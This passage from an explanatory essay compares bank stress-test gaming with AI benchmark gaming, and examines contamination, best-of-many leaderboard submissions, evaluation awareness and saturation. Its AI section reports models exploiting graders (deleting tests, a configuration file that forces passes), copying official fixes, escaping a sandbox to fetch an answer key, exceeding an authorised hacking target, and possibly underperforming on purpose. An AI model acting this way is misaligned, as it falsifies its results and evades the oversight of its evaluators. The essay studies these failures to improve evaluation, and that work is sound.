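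The IMF's economists knew about this kind of test. Canetti's *Addressing Data Gaps on Systemic Tail Risk Measures*, a presentation about a planned IMF study, listed the ability to predict extreme events among the criteria for judging measures of tail risk. Loukoianova's *Tail Risks* (2013), a presentation to G20 officials, described H alongside a separate paper that assessed 11 other indicators against episodes of stress, measured by the share of financial institutions with unusually large negative returns. The comparison was probably easier for indicators based on market prices, which are available for past dates, than for H, which needs a new set of stress tests for each date.

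No later study appears to have checked H against what happened to banks or governments, although EconPapers, a database of economics research, recorded 22 citations of Taleb and colleagues by May 2026. Taleb and Douady's claim that the method "outperforms stress testing" therefore appears untested. The two case studies show that H can be calculated and that it gives a different ranking, but they don't show that the ranking is better.

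Official interest in H faded after a promising start. In 2009 the G20 endorsed a recommendation that the IMF develop standard measures of tail risk. A progress report by the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, counted the paper on H as one of three that completed the conceptual work. But according to the IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2014), the pilot exercise that followed instead tested statistics on how indicators such as capital ratios vary across banks. Such statistics can reveal a weak bank behind a healthy average, but not whether its losses would accelerate.

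In the IMF and FSB's 2015 report of the same name, these statistics replaced tail risk in the next round of recommendations, and the FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022) lists them in the same way. Canetti (2013) did cite H in training slides that discussed the conventional "point" stress test, and the IMF reprinted the paper by Taleb and colleagues in a 2020 book on stress testing. But the IMF's own reading list on stress testing, *Analytical Work on Financial Stability*, omits the paper, and no regulator appears to have made H a standard part of its tests.

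The IMF seems to have put more effort into improving the models. Adrian, Morsink and Schumacher (2020), in *Stress Testing at the IMF*, report that losses in the financial crisis were much larger than earlier stress tests had estimated. The Fund's staff responded by modelling how shocks amplify each other, for example when a shortage of cash makes a bank's losses worse. This addresses the same worry about accelerating harm, but the modellers have to identify the mechanism. Supervisors' use of the results may have changed less. David Aikman, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre in February 2026, argued that recent supervisory stress tests still work mainly as pass–fail checks with largely predetermined outcomes.

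## Do banks optimise for the scenarios they know?

An invented example shows why the trader described by Taleb and colleagues would choose a risk with a probability of 4 percent when the regulator's threshold is 5 percent. Suppose the regulator sets capital requirements by value-at-risk, and a trade earns $1 million in 96 years out of 100 and loses $30 million in the other four. The bank loses an average of $240,000 a year. But the trade requires no capital, because value-at-risk excludes the worst 5 percent of outcomes and the trade never loses money in the other 95 percent. A trader who receives a tenth of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss makes an average of $96,000 a year. If the loss had a probability of 6 percent, value-at-risk would be the full $30 million.

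The trick stops working if a bank makes several such trades that fail independently. With two of them, the chance of at least one disaster is 7.8 percent, above the threshold. But it still works if all the trades fail in the same event, such as a market crash. So the threshold rewards traders for taking risks that cause losses at the same time, which regulators probably want to discourage.

Taleb and colleagues argue from incentives here and offer no data on whether traders behave this way. The best-documented case of institutions passing a known test shortly before failing comes from the American mortgage market.

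### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set their capital partly by a stress test. The test came into force in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

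In all 24 quarters that the test was in force, both companies reported far more capital than it required. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

OFHEO had published every scenario, equation and parameter, so Frame, Gerardi and Willen (*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015) could rebuild the part of the test that forecast defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They first gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model and not the scenario. For the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default within two years, but about 2 percent did.

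OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Frame and colleagues then ran OFHEO's own stress scenario through the original model and two improved versions:

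| Model | When projected losses first exceeded the legal minimum capital (0.45%) | Projected losses when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.70% |

The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 percent in it, compared with almost 18 percent in the real crash, and they rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. If the scenario had used the real path of prices, even the original model would have produced a warning three quarters earlier, and the best version would have done so two years before the collapse. Nobody in 2006 knew that path, but a regulator who had tried several larger falls in house prices might have got some of the same warning,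 even from an outdated model.

It is less clear that the companies gamed the test. Frame and colleagues measured how stale the model had become, and a model can go stale because the world changes, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. They suggest that full disclosure would have let the companies take risks the model did not capture well, but they do not show that the companies chose mortgages for that reason.

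One of their results is evidence against the most obvious kind of gaming. OFHEO's model ignored credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income, so a company could have exploited it by buying loans with low scores and poor documentation. The companies did buy more loans with poor documentation during the boom, but adding these two variables to the model hardly improved its forecasts. Adding local unemployment and county-level house prices helped much more. The companies could still have exploited weaknesses that the data do not record, but the test would probably have failed even if they had not tried.

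Publication seems to have contributed to the failure in a different way, by making the model hard to change. Any revision would have gone through public consultation, and might have angered two companies that spent more than $170 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. An institution can benefit from a fixed test without gaming it if the regulator finds the test too hard to revise.

### How banks behave around the Federal Reserve's tests

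The Federal Reserve's tests have run for longer and cover many more institutions, so researchers can compare banks that take them with banks that do not. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison. According to Sahin (2020), who cites an earlier version of the work, the tested banks cut their dividends significantly more than the others. Lower dividends leave more money in the bank, which is a real improvement unless the bank pays that money out after the test.

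*How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) found in data on individual loans that banks also cut back on the loans that added most to their stress-test losses. Bräuning and Fillat consider this desirable, but a bank that was gaming the test would do the same. Avoiding these loans makes a bank safer if the regulator's model is right about which loans are riskiest, but may only make it look safer if the model is wrong.

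Another study compared banks on either side of the size thresholds at which the testing rules change. According to Brattle's summary, *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns*, the tests reduced risk-taking but made lending more concentrated, because banks moved out of riskier assets. That could be a problem if many banks moved into the same supposedly safe assets.

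Some evidence also suggests that gaming a stress test is difficult, at least when the regulator keeps its models secret. Schneider, Strahan and Yang, in *Bank Stress Testing*, found that the large trading banks faced the toughest tests and responded with more conservative capital plans, but still failed more often than other banks. One would expect these banks to have the most resources for gaming a test.

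None of these findings shows how much banks game the tests. To measure that, a researcher would have to estimate each bank's risk independently of the regulator's model and show that the test results improved by more than the risk fell.

Predictable results are a weaker sign of the same problem. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. They mention that banks have an incentive to avoid investments that the test penalises, but the results will also stay much the same if the banks' portfolios, the scenarios and the models do. A bank can learn from predictable results what to optimise for, but the results don't show that it does so.

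Glasserman and Tangirala's comparison of two scenarios within the 2014 test is more surprising. They plotted each bank's loss rates in the harsher scenario against those in the milder one, and the points for the different kinds of loan fell almost on a straight line, which explained an average of 96 percent of the variation. At Bank of America, losses in every category were a little over 25 percent higher in the harsher scenario. Yet each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, and credit cards, mortgages and business loans might have responded differently to two such complicated recessions.

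So the two scenarios behaved much like two doses of a single stressor, and the test had little of the variety that a suite of different scenarios is supposed to provide. The line does not show whether the response curve was straight, because it runs across types of loan and not across increasing doses. Checking for curvature, as H does, takes three doses, and the Federal Reserve published results for only two.

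### What a secret model gains and costs

A regulator could hide its stress-test model to stop banks from exploiting it. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses this choice mathematically. In its theory, a bank can judge its own risks better than the regulator can. If the regulator reveals its model, the bank can invest in assets that it knows are bad but that will pass the test. If the regulator hides the model, the bank may avoid good investments for fear of failing.

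For example, suppose a sound business loan would earn a bank $2 million, and failing the test would cost it $10 million. If the bank thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the loan would make it fail, the expected cost is $3 million and it will not lend, even if it would have passed under the hidden model. Publishing the model would remove the bank's doubt, but the bank could also use it to find bad loans that pass the test.

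The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failure dropped to 10 percent, the expected cost would be only $1 million and the bank would lend. But an easier test also lets more bad loans through. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may be best, for instance if banks have a large appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would not be very costly. Their result doesn't support complete secrecy or complete openness as a general rule.

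Banks make a similar complaint. In a summary for Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), Leitner and Williams report that banks say even their best preparation could end in an unexpected and costly failure. Leitner and Williams take this seriously because there is evidence that banks lend less when regulation is uncertain.

Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects to secrecy because outsiders cannot check the accuracy of confidential models. The Fannie Mae example supports both this objection and the argument for secrecy. Publishing OFHEO's model made it hard to change, but it also allowed Frame and colleagues to find out what was wrong with it, though only seven years after the companies collapsed.

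### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

For years the Federal Reserve mostly favoured secrecy. According to *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, the Fed strongly resisted publishing its equations and parameters, although in March 2019 it released projected losses for some example portfolios of credit card and business loans.

The banks' objection grew stronger after 2020, when the results began to set the "stress capital buffer", extra capital that each large bank must hold. Covas (2024), testifying to Congress for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, stressed that the models and scenarios now played a significant part in setting capital requirements. American agencies must normally let the public comment on binding rules, and the banks argued that the test had in effect become one. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the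 test, and industry groups sued it the same month.

In October 2025, the Board proposed to publish its models and scenarios and invite comments on them. In his dissent, Michael Barr warned that banks could game the tests by temporarily adjusting their balance sheets, moving into assets whose risks the published model underestimates, or briefly buying hedges that would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. He noted that the Board accepted in the proposal that gaming would increase, but did not estimate by how much.

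Several of Barr's other objections are about how the test could get worse even without gaming. Annual consultation could slow improvements to the models. Banks would complain about assumptions that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them, so the test would gradually get easier. They might also put less work into their own risk management and rely on the Federal Reserve's models, producing what Barr called a "model monoculture" in which every bank has the same blind spots.

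Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three of the models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. That is large, given that the average ratio fell by only 1.6 points in the 2026 test. The Board expected changes to another model, which projects the banks' income before loan losses, to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model would rely on the banks' own estimates of some of their income and costs.

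In February 2026 Barr dissented twice more. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he opposed leaving the buffers at their old levels instead of updating them with that year's results, and cited the freeze as a sign that the tests were already stagnating. He also objected to model changes that made the 2026 test less severe. That June, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported the smallest overall fall in capital since the 2020 reform. The model changes, the scenario's milder recession and safer banks may all have contributed.

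The Board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, and only Barr voted against them. Bao (2026), reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them as largely the same as the proposal. The Federal Reserve will invite comments each year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50 percent less volatile without materially changing their overall level.

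The arithmetic of averaging may explain much of that 50 percent. When a new result enters a two-year average, the average changes by half the difference between the new result and the one that drops out. If results vary randomly from year to year, this halves the typical change. Averaging also delays the response to a sudden rise in a bank's risk, because only half the effect appears in the first year. A bank that tidies up its balance sheet for one test would gain half as much, but would keep the gain for two years.

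Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the reforms, saying they made the test transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk. She argued that the public could be more confident that capital requirements reflected the risks banks were taking. Barr, by contrast, had complained that the proposed models were less detailed and less sensitive to risk. The banking associations said that openness and public comment would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital.

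The Bank Policy Institute has also argued that a test can work even if the scenario changes little from year to year, because each bank would still face a severe recession and the test would still account for its income and for losses that occur together. The Institute accepts that some variation is necessary. Its argument is a reasonable defence of using a fixed scenario to compare banks, but it does not address the concern that banks will shift towards risks the scenario does not test.

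Both sides have a point, and the evidence does not show which effect is larger. OFHEO's experience supports Barr's warning that published models go out of date. However, the new rules provide for annual consultation, whereas OFHEO did not update its model after publishing it. Nobody has yet measured how much large banks game a Federal Reserve model whose details they know, because they have not had one for long. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would avoid the problem by using the test only to look for weaknesses, not to set capital. That would remove much of the reward for gaming the test, but it would also greatly reduce the test's influence on banks.

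### When modelled losses stop growing

David Aikman's criticism for the Systemic Risk Centre would apply even if no bank gamed a test. His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, in which global growth fell by about seven standard deviations. The banks' main capital ratio fell by only five or six percentage points, and no major bank fell below its minimum. Around the same time, a measure based on share prices implied that British banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital in a severe market decline.

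Aikman acknowledges that such market measures are imperfect and that the banks may have become very resilient. But he finds such resilience hard to believe, because the models leave out much of what makes a crisis worse. Most tests do not include chaotic failures of large foreign banks or a spiral in which losses and cash shortages feed each other. They assume that banks can still borrow, although at higher rates, and that banks know when the recession will end. They also rely heavily on the banks' own models, which they typically estimated on data from calmer periods.

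These omissions matter little in a mild recession and a great deal in a severe one, so the model's error grows with the dose. The following invented figures show the consequences for a bank that starts with a capital ratio of 15 percent:

| Fall in growth | Capital ratio in the model | True capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 standard deviations | 10.0 | 7.0 |
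| 7 standard deviations | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| H | +0.25 | −1.5 |

Making the fixed scenario harsher does little to expose the bank's weakness here. Going from five to seven standard deviations lowers the bank's capital by half a point in the model, but in reality it wipes out all the capital the bank has left. H also misses the acceleration in losses, as it did for the earlier bank whose model had a curved error. In this case it even has the wrong sign, so the bank appears antifragile. Aikman's one example cannot establish that real models flatten in this way. To find out, a regulator would have to run the same model at several levels of severity and publish all the results.

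Barr describes a similar problem in the American models. He says that the proposed mortgage model captures fewer nonlinear effects because it leaves out regional differences in losses. Suppose that mortgage losses are 1, 6 and 20 percent when house prices fall by 10, 30 and 50 percent. If prices fall by 30 percent everywhere, losses are 6 percent. If they fall by 10 percent in half the country and 50 percent in the other half, the average fall is the same but losses are 10.5 percent. A model that uses only the national average will miss this effect, which is another example of Jensen's inequality. The improvement that Frame and colleagues got from county-level prices suggests that regional differences can matter in practice.

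Gaming could increase the model's error. If a bank moves into assets whose extreme losses the published model underestimates, its true response curve bends further downward while the modelled curve hardly changes. Running more doses through the same model would not reveal this. The smaller shocks that Aikman favours would at least keep the models closer to the data they were built on. He also recommends reverse stress tests, in which the tester assumes that a bank has failed and looks for what could have caused it.

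## How do AI benchmarks lose their meaning when developers and models optimise for them?

Benchmark scores influence which AI models people use and which research gets funding, so developers have reason to raise them even without an official pass mark. A score can rise without an equal rise in ability if a model has trained on the questions, if its developer publishes only the best of many attempts, or if the model finds a way to fool the grader. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Fooling the grader and recognising the test have no close counterpart in bank stress tests, because a simulated bank can't look for loopholes.

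### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, that text can end up in the next model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen even if nobody intends to cheat.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to look for leaked benchmark questions. The researchers tested four publicly available base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question, its options and its reference answer matched.

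By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leaked 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. It even reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the programming problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
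|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when the scores are adjusted. The adjustment is probably too harsh, because a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to work it out. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ERNIE's score falls from 91 to 17 percent, which is unlikely to reflect its real ability.

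But the method also misses anything a model has learned but cannot recite. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can remain in the training data after a developer removes the question itself. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable.

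Contamination can also give a model information it could not work out from the task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and hidden tests check whether a model has fixed them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that one of the company's models questioned three others about these tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added it.

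Some models also seem to have learned the hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 23 percent of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that it had never received, which its predecessor never did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. Contamination thus inflated the score and also led the model to ignore the task's instructions.

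### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users write a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Users keep asking new questions, so memorising a fixed set is of limited use.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the organisers of Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

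Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If the luck is normally distributed, the best of two scores will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the true level, the best of 10 will be 1.54 above it, and the best of 27 will be about 2 above it.

To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of almost 11 if these are 95 percent margins. With that much variation, a company that submitted 27 identical models could expect luck alone to raise its highest score by a little over 20 points.

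Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, so choosing the best would also have selected for qualities that voters actually preferred. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. New votes on the winning version would show how much of its lead was luck.

Companies with many models on the leaderboard also collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefits for other tasks were limited. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and published their method.

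### Fooling the grader

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files and use other software over many steps. A program usually grades the result. If the agent can access that program, or change something it relies on, it can get a high score without doing the task. For example, *ImpossibleBench* describes how an agent might delete failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

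Wang, Li and colleagues built a tool that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). In SWE-bench, an agent can add a nine-line configuration file to the code it submits. The testing software loads this file automatically, and the file changes every test result to a pass. The tool achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks, and it found 219 separate flaws.

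Wang and colleagues repaired some of the benchmarks. On the four with the soundest designs, three rounds of fixes reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10 percent. On several others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the fixes blocked the original exploit, but the tool soon found another. These benchmarks ran the agent and the grading in the same environment, and small repairs could not separate them.

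This audit measured how vulnerable the benchmarks are, but it gives little evidence of how often models exploit them in practice. Wang and colleagues cite some real cases. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but the model had found about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the software's version history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61 percent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit the grading in more than 30 percent of its evaluation runs.

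Newer models still sometimes look up benchmark answers. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution.

The rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a hacking task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

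Evaluators need a clear rule for counting these attempts. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show what it was trying to do. The attempt still counts if the agent later reversed the change or a safeguard blocked it. The model doesn't have to admit the attempt in its written reasoning, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

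### Recognising the test

An agent can exploit a grader without detecting that it is being tested. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore separates this behaviour from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness matters most for safety tests, where evaluators want to know how a model will behave when nobody is checking.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and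 perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model outperformed its older ones.

Part of this may reflect the style of the transcripts. Every model that judged the transcripts, whichever company made it, found real conversations with Claude models more natural. Even after Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect, the models did much better than chance.

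Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the safety report published with a new model. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. When they counted single turns of conversation, they found internal signs without any mention of a test in 6.5 percent, and the model mentioned a test in 1.1 percent. An evaluator who read only the model's text would have missed most of these cases. Two months later, Anthropic described the rates for its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

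The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signals of awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

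The effect may also be fairly superficial. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, reports that the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of training runs on coding tasks where cheating was a particular risk. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could raise or lower its score. It might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation is fake and nobody will get hurt. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. So evaluators can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

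In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as people intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI published alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested. That caution applies to results like Astra's zero on the hacking test.

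### When every model scores close to 100 percent

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models have become good at it, which is called saturation. Saturation differs from gaming because the ability may have improved as much as the score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. A better model could gain only another 2.4 points, and two models that both scored 100 percent might still differ greatly on harder problems.

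OpenAI's published results for five models show how much a saturated benchmark can hide. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while Terminal-Bench Science is a newer set of scientific tasks for agents:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% |
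| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% |

All five are within four points of one another on the first benchmark, but 43 points separate the best and worst on the second.

Faulty questions can lower the highest score that a model can honestly reach on a benchmark. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests rejected code that worked. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84 percent on the full benchmark. Near that limit, remembering the hidden requirements is one of the few ways left to improve, so contamination can matter more as a benchmark saturates.

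OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of those tasks were unfairly hard, while others had such weak tests that incomplete solutions passed, so it is unclear what score an honest, perfect programmer would get.

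### Testing with fresh questions

Researchers can check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. Two projects from 2024 did this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GSM1k consists of new problems in the same style, while GSM-Symbolic changes details such as the names and numbers in existing problems.

The size of the drop depends on ability as well as memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the old questions and can solve a share p of any questions it has not seen. Then

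old score = m + (1 − m)p

new score = p

drop = m(1 − p)

If a model has memorised 40 percent of the questions and can solve half of the others, it scores 70 percent on the old set and 50 on the new one. A model that has memorised as many but can solve 95 percent of the others drops only from 97 to 95. The drop therefore measures how much memorisation raised the score, and a small drop doesn't prove the training data was clean.

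It is also difficult to make the new questions as hard as the originals. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared original benchmark questions with paraphrases. On the HellaSwag benchmark, even models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. They therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from that of the model they were testing.

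Two of the most recent results are hard to interpret without such a comparison. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These drops of about 13 and 16 points could mean both models had adapted too closely to the original benchmark. But the drops are similar, so the changes may also have made the tasks harder for all models.

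The second result comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original and 39.0 percent on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit, so it is unclear how much of Astra's 61-point drop is due to memorisation. The new version can still measure further progress, which the original can't do now that Astra has scored 100 percent.

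A fresh-copy test can't reveal curvature, because it changes the questions but keeps the stressor at the same level. New questions about 20-page documents could show whether the invented models A and B had memorised the old ones, but not that B's accuracy collapses on longer documents. A model could also have memorised half the questions and still lose accuracy at a steady rate as documents get longer.

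### Why evaluators still use fixed suites

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, borrow Taleb's vocabulary to argue that static benchmarks give developers a false sense of security. They want developers to keep exposing AI systems to new stressors and learn from the failures. They call a system "antifragile" if it improves over time in this way, whereas Taleb's indicator measures the shape of a response curve at one moment. The paper offers arguments and theorems but no measurements of how much static benchmarks miss.

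The main advantage of a fixed suite is that it lets people compare models, and the comparison can remain valid despite a fair amount of contamination. If every model has memorised about the same share of the questions, all the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 models on original questions and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was still 0.972.

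Those models are mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and contamination may now vary more between models. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, rankings changed noticeably once some models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points. ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests that this can happen, although the adjustment behind it was harsher than a paraphrase test.

Running a fixed suite on a new model also takes little extra work, while repeating it at five doses would take about five times as much. Testers can therefore cover many different abilities, which can reveal weaknesses that nobody would have thought to look for with a single stressor. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.4 points below GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, but on a test of transcribing string quartets from sheet music it scored 0.19 out of 1 against Astra's 0.84.

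Benchmark makers can also replace questions or keep them private. According to Epoch AI, the makers of DeepSWE wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the underlying public software projects. Agents work without internet access, so they can't download an answer key, and the graders check what the code does, not how the agent wrote it. This work is expensive, and outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, just as they can't check a secret stress-test model. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they had its tasks and tests.

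There is also good evidence that much of the recent rise in scores reflects real ability. On the new version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent, and Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test. In mathematics, researchers had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to prove a bound of 186, which no model could have copied from its training data.

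## How would the indicator be computed for an AI model?

H needs only three results from the same test at evenly spaced doses, so an evaluator can calculate it for an AI model as easily as for a bank. Model B in the earlier invented example answered 83, 80 and 62 percent of questions correctly about documents of 10, 20 and 30 pages. At 20 pages,

H = (83 + 62) / 2 − 80 = −7.5 points

Model A scored 85, 80 and 75 percent, so its H is zero. If people gave model B 10-page documents half the time and 30-page documents the other half, it would answer 72.5 percent of questions correctly, while a benchmark of 20-page documents would suggest 80 percent.

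H is hard to interpret. Accuracy can't rise above 100 percent or fall below zero, which bends the response curve whether or not the model is brittle. Each score also contains some random error, and H combines the error from three scores.

### Running the test

The IMF paper's procedure needs only small changes:

1. Choose an outcome and a stressor with a dose that can be measured in equal units.
2. Choose a central dose and a step, Δ.
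3. Prepare the same tasks at each dose and keep everything else the same.
4. Run one unchanged model at every dose, with the same instructions, tools and settings.
5. Report the outcome at every dose alongside H.

The third step is often the hardest, because many stressors change something else as well:

| Stressor | Possible dose | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
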